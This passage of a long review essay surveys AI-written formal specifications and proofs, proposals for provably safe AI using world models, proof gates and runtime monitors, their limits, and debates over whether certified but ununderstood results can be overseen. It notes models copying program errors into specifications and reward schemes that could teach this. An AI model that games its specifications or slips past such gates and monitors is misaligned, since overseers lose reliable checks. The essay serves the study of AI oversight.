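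An AI system can also write the specification after seeing the program, but it may then copy the program's mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 human-written programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave three models each program with its problem description and asked for a specification, without revealing whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a wrong program, but each model produced a faithful one for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the remaining specifications were malformed, faulty in a way that still made verification fail, or too complex to classify.

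The dangerous cases are the wrong programs that passed. With GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, 33 passed, under 4% of the wrong programs. In 27 of those, the model had written the program's error into the specification. But only 126 of the 500 correct programs passed under the same conditions, so about one in five of the programs that passed was wrong. That share would be lower in a collection with fewer wrong programs, but it shows that a successful verification can be weak evidence that a program is correct when the same model has read the code and written the specification.

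Wang and colleagues also found that copying the code can help a specification pass. On correct programs, 23% of specifications passed when the models saw only the code, compared with 18% when they also saw the problem description. One program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a growing pattern. A specification that repeated the formula passed immediately, while one based on the problem's description of the pattern failed because the verifier couldn't complete the proof. A developer who rewards a model for every verified program may be teaching it to describe what the code does instead of what it should do.

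### What a verified program can still get wrong

One way to avoid these difficulties is to prove something simple about a program. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, published proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such work used to take experts years.

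Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved in Rocq that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, whereas a fuzz test could have sampled only some of those inputs. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

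"It doesn't crash" is easy to understand, but it is only a small part of what users want. A library that unpacked every compressed file into a blank page would satisfy it. The proofs are limited even in what they show about crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover particular entry points to the libraries and assume a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system.

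In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to say which properties of which system they have verified, instead of talking about "formally verified software". He argues that the proofs need no human review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover do. Because a proof covers all cases, a mistake in any of these can invalidate it. He notes that CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4, the verified core of an operating system, both had bugs despite extensive peer review, and AI has now increased the volume of verified software far beyond what reviewers can examine that thoroughly.

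In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes a case that fits this argument. Fuzz tests on a Lean-verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program runs past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use, and the proof didn't cover it.

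Keles is right about the wording, but his comparison with testing is one-sided because it considers only tests that fail. He trusts a bug report more than a claim of verification because a person can read the report and confirm the bug. But when a program passes a thousand tests, nobody knows what it will do on the next input. The no-crash proofs show that the program won't crash on any input they cover, as long as the model of the machine is accurate.

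Some requirements stay out of specifications because nobody knows how to write them down. Wayne teaches TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once. In *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), he reminds enthusiasts that they have to state a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+ can't express every property. Keles thinks the difficulty grows as software gets closer to its users. Engineers can define what a database must do, but no formula captures what makes a user interface good.

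Miranda is much more optimistic, suggesting that most of what people care about, even love, has a mathematical form. He gives no example of such a specification, and it is hard to see how a reader would tell whether one was right. Formalising a vague aim moves the difficulty from the proof to the statement, and the kernel can't check whether the statement captures the aim. Specifying harm in the physical world raises the same problem.

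### Ways to check a specification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. The most direct remedy is for people to read every definition. In mathematics they can share the work, because thousands of theorems use the same definitions. Specialists could vet the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups once for everybody, as others did for Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They would have to pay attention to Lean's conventions as well as its logic. Eigner and colleagues mention that Lean assigns 0 to the greatest lower bound of an empty set, so an object that doesn't exist can look well defined.

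This saves less work in software, since every program has its own requirements. Bursuc and colleagues also note that specifications in existing benchmarks sometimes repeat the algorithm, which makes them hardly easier to read than the program.

People can also test a specification on examples. Given the input 3, 1, 2, a specification for sorting should allow the output 1, 2, 3 and reject both 3, 2, 1 and the empty list. Vempaty and colleagues describe a tool, Post2Exe, that automates this by turning a requirement into runnable code. Only wrong outputs can reveal that a requirement is too weak, and somebody has to think of them. Many mathematical statements concern infinitely many cases and can't be tested whole, but people can still test the definitions inside them, for instance by confirming that 7 counts as prime and 9 doesn't.

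Another approach is to prove things that should follow if the definitions are right. Buzzard says the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement of the classification is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof gives less protection against a definition that lets in too much, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove. Proving that everything on the list is a finite simple group would catch many such errors, though not a definition that amounted to "any finite simple group". Eigner and colleagues suggest testing assumptions in a similar way, by changing one and running the check again. If the proof still succeeds when it ought to fail, it never used that assumption.

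Two people or AI systems can also formalise the same request separately and try to prove the versions equivalent. If the versions differ, at least one is wrong or the request was ambiguous. Agreement between AI systems makes a careless slip by one of them less likely, but it is weak evidence against misreadings that similar training would give to both. Eigner and colleagues point out that both systems may misread the request in the same way, but they go too far in holding that agreement is never evidence of a faithful translation.

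The last remedy is to translate the specification back into ordinary language. In the tool that Amster and colleagues built, one model describes the specification in English without seeing the request, and a second model compares that description with the request. Hiding the request keeps the first model from reading it into the specification. In one case the request was to remove the first element of an array, and the description showed that the specification required removing the last.

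They tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. All 182 faulty Dafny specifications had passed verification. Scores averaged the share of good specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones caught. A single model that saw both texts scored 80% to 84%, depending on the language, and the two-step tool scored 88% to 93%. Most of the improvement over a single model with the same guidance came from fewer false alarms. The tool caught 88% of faulty Lean statements, while the single model with guidance caught 96%. An overseer who worries mainly about false assurance might prefer the simpler method, or run both.

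Bastounis and colleagues object that translating the formal statement back into English has the same problem, because the English version may be unfaithful too. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This rules out a perfect automatic translator but doesn't show that ordinary statements are hard to translate. The results of Amster and colleagues suggest that imperfect checks catch most errors.

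Some ambiguous claims have no correct formal statement until someone chooses a reading. If a paper says that the largest value is 0.37, the formal statement depends on whether the author meant exactly 0.37 or a rounded figure. Eigner and colleagues' system splits such a claim into two readings and checks both. In a trial on one ambiguous claim, it refuted one reading and proved the other, and only the person who made the claim could say which they had meant.

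## Proofs that an AI system's actions are safe

Some researchers propose using proof checking to control AI systems whose plans nobody can follow. The AI system would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and a simple program would allow the action only if the proof passes.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They build on *proof-carrying code*, from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A computer using it runs a program only after checking a proof that comes with the program.

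Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical devices. Secure hardware would check a rule before a drone took off or a factory machine started, and computer chips would run only programs with valid proofs. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software would output only designs with a proof that they were safe for humans. The DNA synthesizer and the drones meant to spread the virus would also need proofs, so the attack would fail if any one of these checks worked.

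An AI system could supply proofs that its own actions are safe while remaining a black box. Alternatively, it could write an ordinary program with a proof attached, which people would run instead of the AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most powerful deployed systems to be ordinary programs of this kind, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

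Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general design with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* issues a certificate that, if the world model is right, the system or one of its outputs meets the specification.

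Without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. It can show when a controller sends the command "open the valve", but not whether the tank then overflows. The safety certificate may be a full proof, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. None of these requires anyone to understand the AI system.

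Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked. At the bottom of the scale for world models, developers have no model and rely on whatever the training data contained. Higher levels include a trained simulator that nobody can read, models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed.

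Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete formal account of everything people might want. Hand-written rules for limited properties fall in between, and engineers already use them to keep robots and drones within a safe region.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose the specification is that the water in a tank never rises above 1,000 cm. A controller reads a level sensor every 10 seconds and shuts the inlet valve if the reading is above 960 cm. According to the world model, the sensor is never wrong by more than 5 cm, the open valve raises the level by at most 2 cm per second, and the valve takes at most 5 seconds to close.

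The proof considers the worst case. The sensor reads 960, so the valve stays open, but the true level may be 965. By the next reading, it may be 985. If that reading is above 960, the controller shuts the valve, and the level can rise another 10 cm while it closes, to 995. If the reading is 960 or less, the true level is again at most 965 and the same argument applies again. The level therefore stays within the limit for as long as the controller runs, provided that at the start the level was within the limit and the valve was shut.

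The arithmetic is certain, but its inputs come from measurement and inspection:

| Assumption | Where it comes from | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate to 5 cm | Calibration | The float sticks |
| The level rises by at most 2 cm per second | The pump's rating and the tank's dimensions | Somebody fits a larger pump |
| The valve closes within 5 seconds | Timed trials | Debris jams it |
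| No other water gets in | Inspection of the site | Rain enters through an open hatch |
| The controller takes a reading every 10 seconds | Tests of the hardware | The computer freezes |

If a larger pump raises the level by 2.5 cm per second, the worst case becomes 965 + 2.5 × 15, or 1,002.5 cm. The tank can then overflow, although every step of the proof is still valid.

The model leaves out how much water the town uses. Using water only lowers the level, so the proof covers every pattern of demand. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour the same way, since a readable model is unlikely to predict it accurately. The world model gives a range of things people might do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them.

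An AI system could now plan the pumping, perhaps to buy electricity when it is cheap. It can ask to keep the valve open for *t* seconds, and a small program called the gate grants the request only if the reading + 5 + 2 × (*t* + 5) is at most 1,000. At a reading of 700 cm, a request for 100 seconds gives 915, so the gate opens the valve. At 800 cm, the same request gives 1,015, so the gate refuses. Nobody has to understand the AI system's plan or trust the system for the tank to be safe.

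### Can anyone model a virus?

Critics of these proposals accept that engineers can prove things about tanks, but object that nobody has a comparable world model for the dangers that matter most. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, somebody would have to model what it could do in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with 2 billion atoms. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks.

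Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the laws of physics alone don't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the cells it meets. They would infer such facts from observation and allow for the uncertainty. Collecting the data is a huge task. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes, and the whole brain is about a million times larger.

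The proof also gives no protection once an assumption fails. Engineers used formal methods to check part of the onboard computer design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. That check couldn't cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes the general point that a proof about software leaves the connection between the specification and the world unproved. Someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with a safety proof must also confirm that the machine is the one the proof describes.

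Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather rely on testing, because a year of successful tests on the tank is good evidence only if nobody fits a larger pump afterwards, an assumption the testers may never have written down. But the reply doesn't show that anyone can build a good enough model of a virus.

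They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world accurately, so accurate models must be possible. But a proof of safety must cover every way the sequence could do harm, while an attacker needs only one plan to work. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that no auditor can read.

### Putting a number on the model's errors

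Another reply is to include the world model's unreliability in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe under the model for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The tank's controller takes 8,640 readings a day. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 99% for a day but only about 4% for a year. The tank could still be unlikely to overflow, since many errors in the model would do no harm. But a 99% guarantee for a year requires an ε of about 3 in a billion, which someone has to justify from experience. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing inadequate for long-term guarantees partly because conditions change after the tests, and an estimate of ε has the same weakness.

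They therefore want people to be able to monitor the relevant parts of the world model while the system runs. In the tank, the reading should never rise by more than 30 cm between one measurement and the next, which allows for 20 cm of water and a 5 cm error in each reading. A bigger jump shows that an assumption has failed, and the controller can shut the valve. The larger pump could still go unnoticed, because it adds only 25 cm between readings. Monitoring also works best where stopping is safe, which is usually true of shutting a valve but not of stopping an aircraft in mid-air.

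### Starting with computers

Proponents can also start where a world model is easier to build. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest cybersecurity, where they think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Software follows exact rules, so engineers can model it far better than a human body. A proof of this property would rule out many attacks, but not logins with stolen passwords, because those are valid credentials.

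It is much harder to prove that an AI system's program won't damage *other* people's computers. The specification would have to cover every machine the program could reach, including any flaws in those machines that nobody has found yet. A strict gate could block all outside connections, but then the program couldn't do anything useful on the internet.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro regarded writing programs to a specification and proving them correct as the hard steps. AI has since made both much easier. Smith reports that Claude's proofs that open-source libraries won't crash apply even to compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes. These advances answer the complaint that formal verification takes too much expert labour, but not the critics' other complaints, because writing proofs faster doesn't improve a model of a virus or the measurements that go into it.

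### What the halting problem rules out

Some critics argue that proving AI safe is mathematically impossible. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which requires correctly determining for every program whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

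In the tank example, suppose a program, the judge, could determine whether any given controller will ever overfill the tank. For any program P, we can build a controller that keeps the valve shut while it runs P and opens the valve for good if P stops. This controller overfills the tank if and only if P stops, so the judge could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the judge cannot exist.

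This rules out a judge that is right about *every* controller, but not a checker that accepts only controllers with valid proofs. Such a checker will reject some safe controllers, including any built around a P that runs forever when nobody can prove that it does. People can then use a different controller, or put the gate between the rejected one and the valve. With the gate in place, the tank would be safe whether or not P stops, because the proof is about the gate and doesn't depend on P.

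*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) takes the impossibility argument much further. Its first main result is that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time, all at once. "Completely" means that the algorithm recognises every safe system. A rule that accepts only systems proven safe gives up this completeness.

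Real computers are finite, and Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI systems designed to halt on them would avoid the problem, because a verifier could in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for one fixed system, though the check may take impossibly long. But a theorem that Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a general procedure for certifying safety across all finite systems, and a system that rewrites itself may become any of them.

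The paper's second main result is that no algorithm can tell, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next change to itself. The theorem doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's broader conclusion that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and which are therefore narrow, can have a lasting certificate. The AI system that plans the pumping could rewrite its planning program every night, and the tank would never overflow as long as the world model stayed accurate and the system couldn't alter the gate. More generally, people could let a system install only those changes that come with a proof of safety.

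Gumbau Mezquita would probably reply that these are restrictions, since the paper lists proof-carrying code among the methods that must give up generality, speed of verification or exactness. Proponents could agree, because they want to choose systems they can verify and don't need to verify every possible system.

According to NIST, the US standards institute, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Gödel's reasoning to prove that no fixed set of guardrails around a chatbot can withstand every prompt from an adaptive attacker. NIST concludes that developers must keep monitoring and updating their defences. Limiting one number, as the tank's gate does, is much easier than recognising harmful requests in ordinary language.

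### What people give up by insisting on proof

A system that acts only on proofs has to forgo some safe actions. At a reading of 800 cm, the gate blocked a request to open the valve for 100 seconds. If the town was using a lot of water at the time, the request was safe, and the AI system may have had good evidence for that. The engineers could add a minimum level of demand to the world model, and the gate would then allow more. But the proof would depend on one more assumption, which could be false if a burst main cut off the town.

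For some kinds of work, nobody can state the requirement at all. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it and what they do next. Its developers could instead require that it never give advice it believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. They therefore have to oversee most AI advice, strategies and forecasts by means other than proof, or do without them.

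Another drawback of Tegmark and Omohundro's preference for ordinary programs is that the most capable AI systems are neural networks. They hope that AI will be able to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that people can verify. Unless that works for large language models, their approach would rule out deploying the systems that people now find most useful.

### Scalable formal oversight

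*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* sets out a narrower plan for auditing what AI systems generate. The basic method in von Hippel's *Proofs, Not Prayers* is to ask an AI system for a program, such as a calculator app, and a proof that the program has no security holes or unintended behaviour. Another technique is to build monitors that enforce precise rules about what an AI agent may access.

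Von Hippel co-founded a company that translates informal requirements into formal ones, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but he acknowledges that it can't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon and that it costs more than having no safety system. He also hopes that the required properties could broadly encode the values people want AI to follow. That seems too optimistic, since even a specification for sorting a list can be wrong.

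*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of formal methods for checking agents' plans. Runtime monitoring is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. The formal rules that AI writes for agents, like its specifications for ordinary software, often don't mean what was intended. No approach yet meets all five goals: accepting only safe plans, accepting all safe plans, working at large scale, using rules with the intended meaning, and keeping the agent useful.

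The review also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and then tries to book a replacement that breaks the airline's rules. A monitor that blocks the booking prevents an unsafe action but leaves the customer without a flight. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check the whole plan before the cancellation, and current guarantees are weakest for longer plans.

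Much of the practical work therefore focuses on the computers around the AI system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that verification would leave AI agents fewer weaknesses to exploit, even though it can't remove every risk. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets out the plans of ARIA, a British government research agency that is funding both the mathematical foundations and applications to real problems. The programme's long-term goal is AI that people can trust in work that now needs human oversight at every step. The programme issued a call for cybersecurity proposals in May 2026, which is cited in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026).

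Galois' *High Voltage* describes an AI-assisted attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux operating system, the part of the WireGuard software that sets up an encrypted connection between two computers. The project aims to prove that this widely deployed code follows its specification and handles memory safely, and to test how far current tools can go. If the attempt fails, Galois plans to publish exactly where the tools, the methods or the AI fell short.

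## What is missing when a result is certified but not understood

A proof can pass every proof-checking kernel, and experts can agree that its statement is the right one, without anyone knowing why the theorem is true. In the 1970s, long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians and philosophers were arguing about whether this matters.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain an arrangement of regions from a certain list, and that a map containing any arrangement on the list can't be the smallest, so no such map exists. The list had more than a thousand entries, and they needed a computer to check them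 because nobody could do the calculations by hand in a lifetime. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's account of an early talk on the proof, where listeners over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct and those under 40 couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what "proof" means. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, formalizable and *surveyable*, which means that a person can look it over and check it. The four-colour proof was convincing and formalizable, but nobody could survey it. People accepted the computer's part because their experience with computers had led them to trust the machines. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment, and that this knowledge was open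 to the same kinds of error as experimental results.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A proof too hard for one reader is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is one too long for any reader. Detlefsen and Luker pointed out that calculation relies on experience whether a person or a machine does it. Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a mathematician's.

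Secco and Pereira observe that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for checking every step and sometimes for taking in the whole proof at a glance. Following Bassler, they call a proof *locally* surveyable if a person can check all its steps, and *globally* surveyable if a person can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken could explain why their list of cases was enough to prove the four-colour theorem, but no person could check every step, so their proof was only globally surveyable. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was neither when the kernels accepted it, because nobody had yet written out for human readers how its steps fit together.

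Proof assistants are a good substitute for local surveyability. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) recounts that Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 that the kernel of Coq (now Rocq) had checked. This answered the worry about errors in the calculation. But a kernel can't give anyone an understanding of why the steps are enough, and the current dispute is mostly about whether people need that understanding.

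### A proof as a message

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked the idea of proving programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that a proof is a message from one mathematician to others. Colleagues look for mistakes in it, and those who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. Mathematicians' confidence in a theorem comes from this social process. A program's verification can't go through the process because it is so long and dull that nobody will read it, so people must believe it blindly or not at all.

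In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. The example now looks like an argument for proof assistants, since a sound kernel would have rejected at least one of the two contradictory proofs.

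The paper also wrongly predicted that no automatic verifier would ever pass a real program. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reported that a colleague of an editor who was reprinting the paper had accused it of this error. The paper's account of what a programmer would know if the verifier did print "VERIFIED" has lasted better. The programmer would know that the program was provably correct, but not "within what limits it will work" or what would happen beyond them.

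### The dispute in 2026

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renewed the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* after OpenAI released its 722 papers. They make three objections, which they call specification, regress and utility.

The specification objection is that mathematicians discover the right definitions by arguing over proofs. Euler stated in 1750 that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, so its total is 4. Mathematicians debated for another hundred years before settling which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton are right that a kernel can't choose the definition. But it might have shortened the debate by rejecting any proof that covered the hollow cube.

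Their regress objection is that people who trust a Lean proof must trust a long chain of software. They overstate it by including the language model that wrote the proof in that chain, because a kernel checks the finished proof the same way wherever it came from. They also say that Lean's official kernel and nanoda both accepted a false proof because of "shared architectural blind spots", but the bugs in the two kernels were unrelated.

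The utility objection would still apply if the specification and the software were perfect. DeMillo and Lipton hold that a proof is valuable because other people can use its techniques to solve different problems. A verified proof that nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". If a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it, its utility is effectively zero.

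A certified proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a certified proof of the hypothesis would let people rely on their conclusions without the "if". Trying to formalise a proof can also teach its author something, even when the attempt fails. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a 60-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers, and a journal's reviewer advised him to formalise it in Lean. Doing so forced him to state a claim that his manuscript had passed over. The manuscript had relied on certain formulas not being perfect squares, but it needed the stronger claim that their *values* are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of another formula, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Fukui had no proof of the stronger claim, so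 he learned exactly where his argument stopped.

Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, makes a more careful case for the value of ideas. He made his name as a mathematician by solving a well-known problem, but he says that the real innovation was a pair of definitions in an earlier paper that he never submitted to a journal. With those definitions, he needed only a few pages to prove a theorem he counts among his best. Other mathematicians adopted the language he had invented, and it was used in a 700-page book. Mathematicians give jobs and prizes for theorems and little credit for definitions. This did no great harm as long as people could rarely prove a hard theorem without inventing useful concepts, but AI systems may now be able to prove hard theorems without inventing such concepts.

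Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. They also cite incorrect proofs that turned out to be exceptionally valuable. They oppose the Standard View, which Jeremy Avigad and others defend, that an ordinary proof justifies a theorem only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since a proof can fully justify a theorem without teaching anyone anything.

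De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that readability is part of how a proof justifies belief. Mathematicians often trust each other's results, but in principle anyone with the training can check an ordinary proof without trusting anybody. That requires a proof that people can understand and share. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He also thinks that people learn by trying to refute a claim. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail and will see from the failure why two is the maximum, which they would not learn from reading that Lean has accepted the theorem.

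Friedman is right about most people, who can't rerun the checks themselves. But most people also take the human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on trust, so having to trust the checks is a poor reason to prefer a proof that only a few specialists can follow.

Fukui takes the opposite position from De Toffoli and Duede. He holds that the Riemann hypothesis is settled and that understanding can follow. He calls the gap an "understanding debt", which mathematicians have because they want to use the proof's methods, not because they doubt the result. He also lists five jobs that journals have given to referees. A proof assistant can completely do the first, checking that the argument is correct, and part of the second, confirming that the paper proves what its author says. It can't judge whether the result matters, make it understandable or decide who deserves credit.

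### Does oversight require understanding?

These writers are mostly concerned with what mathematics is for. The argument about oversight needs a separate statement:

1. To oversee an output, people must be able to accept, reject or correct it for good reasons.
2. This takes more than knowing that the output meets its specification. They must also be able to notice that the specification asked the wrong question, predict what happens outside it, repair or extend the work, and take responsibility for using it.
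3. Only someone who understands the output can do these things.
4. Nobody understands some of the proofs and programs that AI systems now write.
5. So nobody can oversee those outputs, even if a computer has certified them.

The first premise restates what oversight is, and the fourth is true at present. The problems are in the second, which assumes that every output calls for all four abilities, and the third, which assumes that each ability requires understanding the whole output.

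No certificate can replace a person in noticing that the wrong question was answered. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) explain in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that, to compare a formal statement with an informal question, a machine would first need a formal version of the question, which someone would then have to check. However long this chain becomes, it ends with a person's judgement. But that person needs to understand only the statement and its definitions. In the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the files containing these made up about 0.26% of the Lean code.

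Reading even that much can be hard. Fukui reports that an early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on the value Lean gives the zeta function at 1, where the function is undefined. If that value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. The value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point 1.

Kallel and El Louadi compare one of the August results, a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes, with an earlier result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians published a readable version the same day, and other mathematicians accepted it within weeks. The Connes counterexample came with a Lean proof but no readable version, and people were still arguing about it after four weeks. A critic had objected that the groups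 in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires.

They take this as evidence that certificates don't settle disputes. But by their own account, the formal statement includes the disputed property, defined in the standard way. If so, the kernels have already verified that the groups have it, and the critic would need to find a bug in the kernels or a fault in some other definition. The August result lacked a trusted specialist to read the statement's 223 lines and explain this to everyone else.

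By definition, a certificate can't show how a program will behave outside its specification. People can widen the specification and ask for a new proof, but they have to think of each new case first, whereas someone who understands the program can answer questions that nobody had listed. Experience can partly substitute for understanding. De Millo and colleagues mention a numerical algorithm, Reverse Cuthill–McKee, that programmers used for years because it outperformed an older method in tests, although nobody could prove why. This was reasonable, but a good record is little help in predicting how an algorithm will perform when conditions change.

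**Repairing or extending the work.** A certificate can replace much of the understanding needed to repair a program or proof. De Millo and colleagues argued that changing one line of a verified program might mean verifying the whole program again. That was a serious objection when verification took experts years, but now an AI system can often repair the program and prove the new version, and the kernel will reject a bad repair. People have already reworked the Riemann proof in a similar way. According to Fukui, the shortened version has about 1/150 as many lines, and the kernels accepted it although nobody had yet published a complete readable account.

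A result is harder to extend to new problems when no one understands it. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Terence Tao wrote that people who search for a proof also learn from failed attempts and comparisons with earlier work, and that machine-written proofs can lack this "penumbra" of insight. Joseph Myers added that an AI system might write 1,000 tidy proofs from awkward definitions without flagging the problem, whereas people would notice the inconvenience and choose better definitions. Eric Vergo replied that an AI system's failed attempts can all be kept and studied. Tao agreed that such records had been valuable in his work with AlphaEvolve, an AI system, and were sometimes more interesting than the final results.

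Methods can travel through AI systems too, although Fukui says they "only travel through minds". The Riemann proof grew out of an attempt to transfer an existing method from a related area, and Alpöge says Claude proposed the decisive choice. If people can't follow such work, mathematics may still advance, but people will depend on AI systems for the next step too.

A person has to take responsibility for a certified result, because a certificate can't be held accountable. How much that person must understand depends on what they are responsible for. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one important theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions. This is a fair test for anyone who wants credit for a discovery. Someone who only wants to use the theorem could reasonably take responsibility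 for the definitions and the checks while admitting that they don't know how the proof works.

The situation is less clear when an output directly affects the world. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that people already accept programs that nobody understands, such as neural networks that play chess, because they work. But he adds that the law has largely not settled whether the makers of an AI system are responsible if someone dies while it is driving a car.

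### A theorem and a power grid

The argument that oversight requires understanding is weak in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted the statement before anyone had the proof. Andrew Sutherland also connected the result to inequalities in ordinary arithmetic that don't mention the zeta function's zeros, which is further evidence that the statement means what it should. A theorem doesn't do anything, so it has no behaviour outside its specification to predict. If somebody found a flaw in the proof, mathematicians could treat the results that depend on the hypothesis as conditional again.

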